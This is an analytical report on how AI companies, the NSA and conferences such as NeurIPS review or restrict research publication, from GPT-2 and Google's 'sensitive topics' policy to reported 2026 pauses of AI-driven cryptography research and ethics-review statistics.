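OpenAI took a different approach to GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2. According to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI charged customers to use GPT-3 through a website, and only Microsoft got access to the model itself. The 2018 report had suggested central access as a safety measure, because the operator can watch for misuse and cut off offenders. Central access is also a good way to make money, and a company with either motive would have kept the model to itself. Outsiders could therefore learn much less from this decision than from the one about GPT-2.

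### Google's "sensitive topics"

Google's normal review of research papers looked for problems such as leaked trade secrets. In 2020 the company added a second check for certain topics. *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters investigation republished by Insurance Journal, drew on internal documents and staff interviews. Three employees said the policy began in June. It asked researchers to consult the legal, policy and public-relations teams before starting work on these topics, because even "seemingly inoffensive projects" could raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

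The dozens of topics included:

- bias in Google's own services
- face analysis, and software that sorts people by race, gender or politics
- China, Iran and Israel
- the oil industry, insurance and telecoms
- COVID-19 and religion
- systems that recommend content, such as YouTube's

This written criterion determined only which projects got the extra review, and Reuters described no written test for what reviewers should then allow. The list also has little to do with misuse. Someone could abuse face analysis, but it is hard to see how a wrongdoer would benefit from a paper on bias in Google's search results. Google had made public the factors in its reviews for abuse, but this list was on internal webpages, and outsiders learned about it from employees.

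In at least three cases, Google asked authors to avoid casting its technology in a negative light. In one, a senior manager told researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this didn't mean hiding the real challenges. The researchers had warned in their draft that such systems could promote disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. In the published version, they wrote that the systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. They also removed every reference to Google's products, including YouTube.

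Another paper did involve a possible hazard, since it showed that a language model could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from the internet pages used to train it. A draft explained how this could infringe copyright or break European privacy law. The researchers exchanged more than 100 emails with reviewers and removed that explanation before Google let them publish. The published paper still included the finding, which could interest someone looking for personal data. If the reviewers had mainly been worried about misuse, they would probably have cut the technical details and left the legal discussion in.

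The best-known dispute was over a paper by Timnit Gebru, who led Google's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell. The paper argued that AI that imitates human language could disadvantage marginalised groups. Gebru says Google fired her in December 2020 after she questioned an order not to publish it. Google said it had accepted her resignation. Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review, so the dispute is not clear evidence about that policy.

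Jeff Dean, the senior vice-president in charge, said that the paper dwelt on potential harms without discussing efforts to reduce them. An ordinary journal referee might make the same complaint, but would usually ask the authors to add a paragraph. If Gebru's account is right, Google went much further, and her only recourse was to argue with her managers. Mitchell told Reuters that if researchers couldn't publish appropriate work for reasons unrelated to good peer review, "we're getting into a serious problem of censorship".

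Google declined to comment on the Reuters report. Dean had said earlier that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, out of more than 1,000, and that the company was working to improve its review. These numbers show that Google did not suppress the whole subject, but not how many of those papers criticised Google's own products or what the drafts said.

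### DeepMind's embargo

Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, once had a reputation for publishing freely. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that this had changed, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, which they said were meant to protect the company's lead in AI.

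Management could hold "strategic" papers for up to six months, and some papers never came out. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that these included papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and comparisons that made Gemini look worse than its competitors. The company had also blocked some papers about vulnerabilities in other companies' systems, to avoid seeming hostile. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

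DeepMind replied that it still shared a great deal of research, but acknowledged that its policy had changed. ITdaily traces the change to 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory. The reply is plausible and doesn't contradict the scientists' account, because a laboratory can publish hundreds of papers and still hold back the few that matter most to its competitors.

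The length of the embargo suggests that its purpose is commercial. A commercial lead fades with time, particularly in a fast-moving field, but a dangerous technique doesn't usually become safe after six months unless someone spends that time building a defence, as Microsoft's partners did. One researcher could not imagine DeepMind releasing the Transformer paper today, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. Google published that paper in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on the design it described.

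There is also no obvious safety reason to hide Gemini's poor result on a test. Buyers and regulators would probably be safer if they knew about it. The papers about other companies' vulnerabilities are a harder case, since publishing a flaw can help attackers. But DeepMind could have told the other company privately and published after it fixed the flaw. The reported motive, not wanting to look hostile, has more to do with relations between companies than with the people who use their products.

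Publication restrictions can hurt researchers even when nobody is fired. Scientists need publications to get their next job, and one called a ban on publishing "a career killer". Some left DeepMind because of the restrictions. If those who most want to publish leave, reviewers will face less resistance from those who stay.

### Economic research at OpenAI

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, when he was its senior adviser on preparing for very capable AI. He explained that OpenAI was so prominent, and reviewed its outputs "from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its members to other teams. Brundage had supported the idea of publication review since at least 2018, so his complaint about OpenAI's review is harder to dismiss than one from someone who opposes all restrictions.

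In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the negative economic effects of AI, such as lost jobs. Wired relied on four sources close to the situation, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). At least two members of the economic research team had resigned. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing real research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

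OpenAI answered that it had only expanded the team's scope. It didn't address whether anyone had stopped a particular paper, and the public reports don't identify a stopped paper. The reporting lines give some reason for concern. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that the chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a veteran of political damage control. Chatterji's team had recently announced that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That may well be true, but readers would have more reason to trust it if the team were clearly free to publish bad news.

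A forecast of job losses could not help anyone build a weapon, so if OpenAI did hold such research back, it was not screening for hazards. Outsiders, however, cannot tell a paper withheld for other reasons from one withheld because it is dangerous.

### Telling safety from self-interest

In each of these disputes, the company decided about its own research, and none of the reports describes a formal way for researchers to appeal.

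| | Who decided | Public criteria | Most likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI, with its lead researcher's name on the announcement | None at first, then a list of factors | Misuse, perhaps with some interest in publicity |
| Google papers, 2020 | Senior managers, with legal, policy and public-relations staff | None for sensitive topics | Reputation and legal risk |
| DeepMind papers, 2025 | Management | None known for what counts as "strategic" | Competition and reputation |
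| OpenAI economics, 2025 | Unclear | None known | Reputation, which OpenAI disputes |

The Google case differed a little from the false safety excuse that Whittlestone and Ovadya feared. The reported instructions concerned tone, products, legal exposure and competitors, and Google doesn't seem to have claimed that the papers were dangerous. A review process can therefore come to serve the company's interests without anyone using safety as a false excuse. It is enough that the staff who check for hazards also check for content that could embarrass the company, or that authors can't find out which check their paper failed.

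These reports can't show how common such interference is. People whose papers a company has blocked or rewritten have more reason to call a journalist than those whose papers pass without trouble. Most of the evidence about DeepMind and about OpenAI's economists also comes from anonymous sources. A fair estimate would need a sample of all the papers the company reviewed, with the drafts and the reviewers' comments, which only the company has.

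Outsiders can be more confident that a restriction is about safety if the company names the harm it fears, says what would end the restriction, and shows the withheld material to someone independent. With GPT-2, OpenAI named the harm it feared and shared withheld material with partners, although it chose them itself. Anthropic published its safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, and in 2026 it and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses in cryptography whose details they were withholding. A company that does all this can still benefit commercially from secrecy, but these steps would make it harder to invent a danger.

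### What researchers thought in 2019

Machine-learning researchers were not generally hostile to review before publication, at least in 2019. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's leading conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers contacted, 524 (17%) gave at least partial answers. The survey ran from 16 September to 13 October 2019, after OpenAI had released the third GPT-2 model but before it released the full one.

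The survey found that 59% of respondents agreed that research institutions, including companies, should review potentially harmful work before publication, though only 20% agreed strongly and 39% agreed somewhat. It described this review as a strong norm or policy of "informed, substantive, and serious" discussions about the ethics of publishing. The survey did not cover whether an employer should be able to forbid publication or whether public-relations staff should take part, so respondents could have agreed with the statement and still objected to what Google did the following year.

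Eighty-four percent of respondents thought that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. OpenAI's decision to publish a paper on GPT-2 but withhold the model was therefore closer to mainstream opinion than the outcry suggested.

The low response rate may have biased the results. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, and support for review was higher among those who knew more about AI safety. If people interested in AI safety were also more likely to respond, the 59% figure may overstate support. The answers also predate Google's dispute with Gebru and the commercial boom in chatbots, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

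The researchers were also asked whom they would trust to shape AI in the public interest. They trusted scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations most, followed by OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft, and then other technology companies. This suggests that many of the researchers might have preferred a reviewer from outside the company.

### Attempts at shared norms

Several groups tried to design a more independent review process. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed outside expert panels and a record of papers rejected because of their risks. The record would include each paper's subfield and its authors' affiliations, so that people could check for discrimination. It could also show whether a company rejected criticism of its own products more often than criticism of others'. This would be some of the best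 evidence available on capture by company interests, which may be one reason companies would be reluctant to supply it.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), an academic review of large AI models, suggested that an independent board choose who gets early access during a staged release. When the developer chooses, an auditor who publishes unflattering results may fear losing access to the next model. A board would reduce that fear, though the developer would still have to agree to give the board the model.

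The most developed proposal came from the Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil-society groups. OpenAI took part in its project on publication norms. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) followed two years of meetings and made six recommendations. Researchers should report more about their work, including its possible consequences and the computing power it used, and make it normal to discuss those consequences. Research leaders should review risks early, while a project is still easy to change, and praise staff who point out problems. Conferences and journals should expect papers to discuss their consequences seriously, and have a separate process for deciding whether a paper is too risky to publish as it stands.

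Under the last recommendation, an ordinary peer reviewer would check whether the authors had thought carefully about harm, while a mixed group of experts would assess the harm itself. The Partnership warned against basing that assessment only on the risks that authors list, because this would punish authors for being candid. It also expected that companies might draw attention to minor risks to distract from those connected with their main business.

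The Partnership's recommendations left most of the decisions to judgment, but it suggested that AI research might one day have risk levels, as biology laboratories do. Work might go into a higher level if it made some activity "vastly more scalable", enabled the impersonation of people or was a significant advance in a contentious field. These criteria would be useful prompts for a reviewer, but they are much vaguer than a list of germs. The Partnership acknowledged that the field had no consensus on which research was risky.

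The Partnership also noted that companies rarely publish the details of their internal reviews, and that outsiders find it difficult to tell a legitimate safety concern from an effort to protect valuable intellectual property. One possible remedy was for authors to disclose any edits their employer had made, much as they disclose their funding. Readers of Google's paper on recommendation systems could then have learned that the draft had warned about disinformation and polarisation. But the Partnership had no way to make companies comply, and left the question of enforcement for later.

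## The NSA and research on breaking encryption

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank transfers, private messages and military secrets. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designs codes for the government and breaks those of foreign countries, and outside research can make either job harder. In the 1980s many academics voluntarily let the agency see their papers before publication. In late 2026 news outlets reported that the NSA had asked AI companies to pause some of their research. The agency disputes those reports.

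### A warning letter and secrecy orders

Until the 1970s, most advanced knowledge of codes in the US was secret. Then researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and MIT published the first ideas for public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without agreeing on a secret key beforehand. In 1977 Joseph Meyer, who worked for the NSA but gave only a home address, wrote to the organisers of a conference to warn that talks on the subject could break the law on arms exports. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that the agency's director, Bobby Inman, denied any attempt at suppression and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted alone.

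The talks went ahead, but the letter had some effect. According to Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Ronald Rivest stopped mailing out a paper on the method now known as RSA on the advice of MIT's lawyers, and resumed only later. Public-key cryptography later became the basis of security for internet commerce, so suppressing it could have been a very harmful false positive.

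The government had more power over inventors. Under a 1951 law, a defence agency can have the Patent Office forbid an applicant to disclose an invention. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, received such a secrecy order in 1978 for an encryption device. He could have faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine for disclosing it. The Patent Office did not tell him why it had issued the order, when it would end or how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, the office lifted both orders that year.

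In 1980 the NSA also objected to two grant proposals, one from Rivest and one from Leonard Adleman, another inventor of RSA. It told the National Science Foundation that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security. The foundation eventually funded both, but Adleman had to report any results that might need classification and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them (Wallerstein).

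### The 1981 agreement

Inman wanted a more regular arrangement. At the agency's request, the American Council on Education formed the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its members were the NSA's general counsel and eight people from the academic world. The agency's legal position was weak because the Justice Department had concluded in a 1978 internal memorandum that the government could not constitutionally use the arms-export rules to stop private researchers from publishing their ideas, as Pierce (1984) recounts in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*.

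The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members, who had no security clearances, could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. In January 1981 it approved a two-year voluntary experiment. The NSA would invite authors to send it their papers when they submitted them to journals. It would reply promptly and explain any changes it wanted "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could ask for a review by a five-person committee, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither the committee's advice to the NSA nor the NSA's requests to authors were binding.

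Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that basic research is hard to separate from knowledge that applies directly to real systems, and that a voluntary scheme could be the first step towards a compulsory one. He also thought that poor encryption in banks and businesses was a greater danger to the country than anything foreign governments might learn from academic papers. He suggested that the NSA should "stay ahead of others" instead of limiting public research. Inman gave Davida some reason to worry about compulsion. By April 1982, Inman, then deputy director of the CIA, had twice told scientists that the government might impose restraint if they did not practise it voluntarily, according to The MacNeil-Lehrer Report (1982).

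### Papers submitted and changes requested

| Account | Papers submitted | NSA's response |
|---|---|---|
| Wallerstein, 1982 | About 46 | Security concerns about two, settled with the authors |
| Landau, 1983 | 35 | "Minor changes" suggested in two |
| Landau, in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, 1988 | Over 500 | Changes requested in "a small number" |
| Markoff (1989), in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* | Not given | About 93% approved |

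The early counts differ, but both include two problem papers, about 5% of the total. The later figures are harder to compare. If the agency approved 93% of 500 papers, it had some objection to about 35 of them, and outsiders could not check which ones or why. At least one researcher did not publish because the NSA asked them not to.

Pierce considered the scheme a failure by 1984 and quoted a description of it as "all but officially ignored". This seems too harsh, given that academics published fewer than 100 papers a year on the subject and the NSA had already seen several dozen. But the NSA wanted to see every paper, and the scheme did not achieve that. The agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper, reporting a radical breakthrough, might be published without its review. A voluntary system offers little protection against this because a researcher who makes such a breakthrough may be the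 least willing to submit it.

In 1989 Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox, wrote a paper on fast, cheap encryption. Xerox said the NSA had reviewed the paper and preferred that the company not publish it. The NSA said it had no record of a review. John Gilmore, a consultant who had obtained a copy, sent it to more than 8,000 computer sites around the world. Gilmore (1989) alleged in a July post, *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, that the agency had threatened to stop buying from Xerox. Xerox denied that pressure from the NSA had influenced its decision. Without a record, outsiders could not tell whether this was a security review, a commercial threat or an ordinary business decision.

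The voluntary system was still in effect in 1996, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), which found few requests for changes and no apparent long-term chilling effect on academic research. The system probably mattered less by then because the government had found a stronger tool in export controls. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain that officials who were unable to control research could still control exports. American computer companies made more than half their sales abroad and did not want to build two versions of each product, so export limits also weakened the encryption they sold at home. The government relaxed those rules substantially in January 2000.

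### What happened in late 2026

| Date | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | AI companies privately tell the government about their progress | News report without named sources; the companies confirm that they reported findings |
| Some weeks before 3 December | The NSA asks for a pause | News reports without named sources |
| 2 December | Federal agencies warn about advances in breaking encryption | The agencies |
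| 3 December | The New York Times reports the request for a pause | The newspaper |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI issue a joint statement | The companies |
| 8 December | The NSA disputes the reports of a pause | The agency |

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in their statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, but they were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not affect the new federal standards for post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had reported the findings promptly and consulted officials on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. The companies did not mention a pause or a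 request for one.

The government's descriptions of the danger were not entirely consistent. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said there was no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice that day, the NSA called the companies' findings "a significant threat" to encryption that protects sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They could both be true if the threat is serious but not immediate, or if it mainly affects information that must stay secret for many years.

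The reports of a pause rely on unnamed sources. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the New York Times's sources said that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that Google had also reported progress, though to a lesser extent, and that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei did not know whether all of them had paused.

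The NSA then disputed reports that it had requested a pause, and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). VandeHei attributes the request to the Trump administration, so someone else in government may have made it. Officials and companies may also have understood the same conversation differently. An official may have meant a suggestion as advice, while the company heard an instruction.

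### Review by private conversation

If the reports are right, this was a very informal case-by-case review. The government published no criteria for when it would ask a company to stop, and there is no known appeal procedure or public record of the decision. Even the voluntary system of 1981 had a committee to hear disagreements. That system also covered only finished papers, whereas a pause prevents researchers from finding out whether they have anything to publish.

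This informality has advantages, and speed is the most obvious. The White House took more than a year to replace its policy on dangerous pathogens, while officials and AI companies could discuss a discovery within days and agree on precautions. Only a few companies have models this capable, so officials can also talk to all of them. Wallerstein thought review could work in cryptography around 1980 for similar reasons. The field had only a few dozen researchers, problem papers were rare, and the NSA understood the work.

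The NSA also knows things that an ordinary reviewer doesn't. In the 1970s it recommended changes to a proposed federal encryption standard, and critics suspected that it had planted a secret weakness. According to the National Research Council, some of its changes seem to have strengthened the standard against a kind of attack that few people outside the agency knew about. But the final standard also had a much shorter key, which made it weaker. Outsiders had good reason to be suspicious, and the agency could not have fully answered them without revealing the attack.

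The same suspicion applies in 2026, because an agency that breaks codes can benefit from a weakness nobody else knows about, and might prefer to keep researchers quiet and leave the public exposed. The evidence so far is mostly against this. The NSA publicly urged everyone to move to encryption without these weaknesses, a change that will eventually make the weaknesses useless to its own codebreakers too. Still, only the companies and the government know whether they have disclosed everything users need to know.

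It is also hard to judge whether the companies consented freely. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". A company that expects officials to examine its next model has a reason to agree to a request about its current one, even if the law does not require it to.

### Whether slowing the research would help

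The best argument for a pause is that defenders need time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they intended. Other organisations will probably take longer. Until they finish, a spy could steal each new result, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared theft by China.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argued in early December that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. She favoured careful disclosure, but thought nobody could assume the discoveries would stay inside one country or a few laboratories. In their statement, the companies agreed with the point about adversaries and added that searching for weaknesses is normal in cryptography, because people come to trust a system after many attempts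 to break it have failed. They also said that early discovery gives defenders time to act.

The joint statement provides some evidence for Goldwasser's view. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third group with a similar model could probably do the same. The government's warning may even have made this more likely, because it alerted codebreakers around the world that there were weaknesses to find. In Ovadya and Whittlestone's terms, the government created an attention hazard to get people to fix their systems.

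But Goldwasser's argument is stronger against a long halt than a short one. A six-month delay could be useful if it comes before most banks and governments have changed their encryption, even if a rival eventually finds the same thing. The argument is also mainly about independent discovery, which a pause in America can't prevent. It is less convincing about theft, since a rival can't steal a method that nobody has developed. Officials would have to compare the risk of theft with the risk that a rival finds a weakness first and defenders never hear of it. They would need secret intelligence to do this well, which is one reason to leave the decision to them, but that secrecy also makes their decision almost impossible for anyone else to check.

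### What a written trigger could have said

The government could have decided in advance what kind of discovery a company must report, and what would happen next. Around 1980, the NSA proposed a legal test covering publications "likely to have a discernible adverse impact on the national security" (Pierce). The test was in writing, but it was a standard rather than a rule, and a mathematician couldn't apply it without knowing which foreign codes the NSA was reading.

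A cruder trigger for review caused trouble in 1987. Three Israeli researchers, including Adi Shamir, another inventor of RSA, had applied for an American patent on a way to prove one's identity without revealing any secret. Their application contained the phrase "potential military applications", so the Patent Office had to send it to the defence agencies. The Army requested a secrecy order, apparently without knowing that the inventors were foreign and had already presented the work at several conferences. Scientists and a New York Times reporter called the NSA, and the Patent Office withdrew the order within two days. Shamir believed that the NSA had helped behind the scenes (Landau). If so, the NSA correctly opposed an order that the Army, which had less expertise, had requested.

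A better trigger might be how much an attack reduces the work needed to break an encryption system. Cryptographers judge a system partly by that amount of work, and in a well-designed system each extra bit in the key doubles it. A rule could list the encryption standards in wide use and require a company to notify the government if it finds a way to break one with a thousandth of the work previously needed, which is equivalent to removing about ten bits from the key. A company could apply this test to its own results without a security clearance, and publishing the rule would not reveal any weakness.

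The test would still make mistakes. A system that would take all the world's computers billions of years to break is still safe if the work falls by a factor of 1,000. The government could use an absolute limit instead, such as an estimated cost of less than $10 billion, but then it might hear about a dangerous line of research very late. Either version could miss the situation VandeHei describes, in which researchers have made progress on the mathematics but don't yet have a working attack, so someone would have to judge how promising the progress was.

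Fixed numbers in rules also go out of date. In 1992 the NSA and the software industry agreed on easier export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer could already break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about a month, and computers kept getting faster (Diffie and Landau).

For these reasons, a written trigger would probably work better for reporting a discovery than for stopping research. Officials could then use their judgment about whether to pause the research, within limits set beforehand. For example, a pause could expire after 60 days, the period in Adleman's grant, unless a panel with security clearances renewed it. The company could argue its case to the same panel.

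There is some evidence that researchers would cooperate with clear limits. Pierce notes that voluntary censorship in the United States had mixed results, but that compliance was generally good in the Second World War, when the government issued a narrow code listing the kinds of military information to withhold. Wartime patriotism must have helped, so AI companies might be less cooperative.

Publishing a complete record before a weakness was fixed would be dangerous, since an attacker could learn where to look from even the name of the affected system. But the government could publish how many pauses it requested each year and how long they lasted, and release the details once users had moved to safer encryption.

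## Ethics review at NeurIPS and in Stanford's AI grants

The first outsiders to examine AI researchers' work are usually anonymous conference reviewers. NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, received 21,575 papers for its main programme in 2025. Since 2020, its reviewers have been able to refer papers with possible ethical problems to specialists. A panel at Stanford University conducts a similar review much earlier, when researchers apply for funding.

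### From an impact statement to a written code

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to describe the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. The reviewers who judged a paper's technical merit could also flag it for ethical concerns. According to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), the conference would accept a flagged paper only if a second group, with expertise in ethics and machine learning, also assessed it positively.

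The organisers added written guidance later, starting in 2021 with ethics guidelines and a checklist for authors. They no longer require a separate impact statement. They drafted a code of ethics in 2022 and published the full version in 2023. The current process has five steps, which are described in the NeurIPS handbook (NeurIPS, 2026).

1. Authors fill in the checklist, which covers reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society. Answering "no" to a question is usually not a reason for rejection.
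2. A reviewer, or the area chair who oversees the paper's reviews, can flag it. The form lists eight kinds of major concern, including safety and security, privacy, and human rights.
3. Ethics reviewers comment on the flagged paper and suggest ways to reduce any harm. The authors can reply.
4. The ordinary reviewers and the area chair take these comments into account. Ethics reviewers can't reject a paper themselves.
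5. In extreme cases, the programme chairs, who run the whole process, can reject a paper on ethical grounds however good the science is.

The code contains a few rules. For example, the conference does not accept research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". But most entries on harm to society are things researchers "should consider", such as whether someone could use their technology for fraud or to injure people. An author can comply with these entries by thinking about the harm and writing about it. The conference acknowledges in its 2023 reviewer guidelines that a bright line between ethical and unethical work is not always possible, and asks authors to discuss any potential issues openly.

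Open discussion works well for a biased dataset, because later users can correct for the bias. It works less well for misuse, because a paragraph explaining how a criminal could use a new method may create an attention hazard without making the method any safer. Under the code of ethics, authors should also provide enough information for others to reproduce their results, and put safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse. A team that withholds its source code and prompts, as the researchers who unmasked pseudonymous forum users did, has to decide which of these instructions matters more.

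### Flags and rejections by year

These figures are for the main programme. NeurIPS has a separate track for datasets and benchmarks.

| | Papers submitted | Papers flagged | Ethics reviewers | Outcomes on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | Total not given; 13 reviewed | 22 | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 105 | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
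| 2022 | 10,411 | 362 or 419 | 128 | Not given |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 395 | 396 | Not given |
| 2025 | 21,575 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Comparable figures for 2024 and 2026 don't seem to be public. One of the two totals for 2022 comes from that year's ethics chairs and the other from their successors, who did not explain the difference.

The drop from four rejections to one probably reflects a change of purpose more than better papers. In 2020, ethics reviewers saw only flagged papers that had strong technical reviews, so their opinion could easily decide the outcome. In 2021 they saw nearly all flagged papers, including many that would have been rejected anyway. In *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) described the new approach as "educational, not prohibitive". They rejected the one paper because its authors could not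 have made the necessary changes before the final version was due.

The organisers have not explained the four rejections of 2020 in the same way. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on a computer-science blog, pointed out that an outsider could not tell what criteria the organisers had used. It also warned that enforcing professional ethics can easily turn into rejecting papers because reviewers dislike their research questions.

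Many of the flags were false positives. In 2021, some reviewers flagged papers for badly presented results. In 2022, reviewers flagged 115 main-programme papers without choosing a category, so the ethics chairs had to read them all to identify any problem. They found no apparent issue in 103, according to *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022). In the datasets track, 50 of the 81 flagged papers had no apparent issue. Of the other 31, the chairs considered four serious enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

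The organisers also used a crude written criterion, which caught papers that should have gone to ethics review but that no reviewer had flagged. Late in the 2021 review, they searched all the submissions for terms connected with surveillance and biometric data, and for datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. The chairs did a similar search in 2022. Such a search catches familiar problems with little effort, but only if someone has thought of the right words. A paper on an entirely new kind of attack might contain none of them.

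Across both tracks, the share of papers flagged fell from 4.37% in 2022 to 3.77% in 2023. NeurIPS (2023) took this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. However, the 2023 form began requiring main-programme reviewers to name at least one area of concern, which they had not done for 80 of the papers flagged in 2022. Excluding those 80, the main programme's rate rose from 2.7% in 2022 to 3.2% in 2023.

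At that 3.2% rate, the 2025 conference would have had about 690 flagged papers. With two reviews per paper and at most five papers per reviewer, it would have needed at least 276 ethics reviewers. NeurIPS found 396 volunteers in 2023, so it could probably recruit enough, but finding the right papers to send them looks harder.

### Two committees judging the same papers

NeurIPS has twice tested the consistency of its peer review by giving the same papers to two committees. In 2014 the organisers selected 170 of the 1,678 submissions for the test. They divided the reviewers at random and the area chairs by hand, so that both committees had the necessary expertise. The committees worked independently, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee would have (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with a random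 10% of submissions, and 882 papers went through both reviews.

The committees reached different decisions on about 26% of the papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on about 38%, so the real ones did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. At this level of disagreement, one committee would reject roughly half of the papers that the other accepts. These results are about judgments of scientific quality, such as whether a paper is sound, original and clear, and don't show how well reviewers recognise danger.

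The 2021 organisers did measure that more directly, by counting how often both committees flagged the same paper for ethics review.

| | Second committee flagged it | Second committee did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee flagged it | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| First committee did not | 19 | 840 | 859 |
| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

The committees agreed on 843 papers, or 96%, but 840 of these were papers that neither had flagged. Of the 42 papers that at least one committee flagged, both flagged only 3. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the flags did contain some information. The 39 papers flagged by only one committee were probably a mixture of false alarms and real problems that the other committee missed. If all 39 were real problems, each committee missed about 20.

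One reason for the low overlap is that a single reviewer can flag a paper. At the 2021 conference, only eight papers had flags from more than one reviewer. Whether a paper got an ethics review therefore depended heavily on who read it.

The specialists agreed more often than this, though they saw only papers that somebody had already flagged. Two ethics reviewers examined each of 202 papers. Based on Bengio and colleagues' percentages, they disagreed on about 26% of the papers about whether there was any ethical issue. They agreed that there was none on about 35%, and both apparently saw one on the remaining 39%. If they had answered at random with the same overall frequencies, they would have disagreed on about half.

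These figures cover ethical concerns in general, only some of which are about hazard. In 2021, reviewers flagged 52 papers for inappropriate applications and 51 for privacy and security, the two categories closest to misuse. They flagged 47 for research integrity, which includes plagiarism, a problem that doesn't make a paper more dangerous, and others for bias, copyright or poor documentation. NeurIPS has not published the overlap for each category, and three shared flags would be too few to show much.

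### What authors change after a flag

A correct flag is useful only if somebody acts on it. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied this at ICLR, another leading AI conference, which publishes all its submissions and reviews. They searched for later versions of 1,857 flagged papers that had been withdrawn or rejected, and found them for 446. They then compared the two versions of each paper to see whether its authors had dealt with the concern.

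| Change related to the flag | Papers |
|---|---|
| None visible | 217 (49%) |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 (34%) |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 (17%) |

The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Only three of the 25 authors invited for an interview agreed, and one of them described peer review as closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research.

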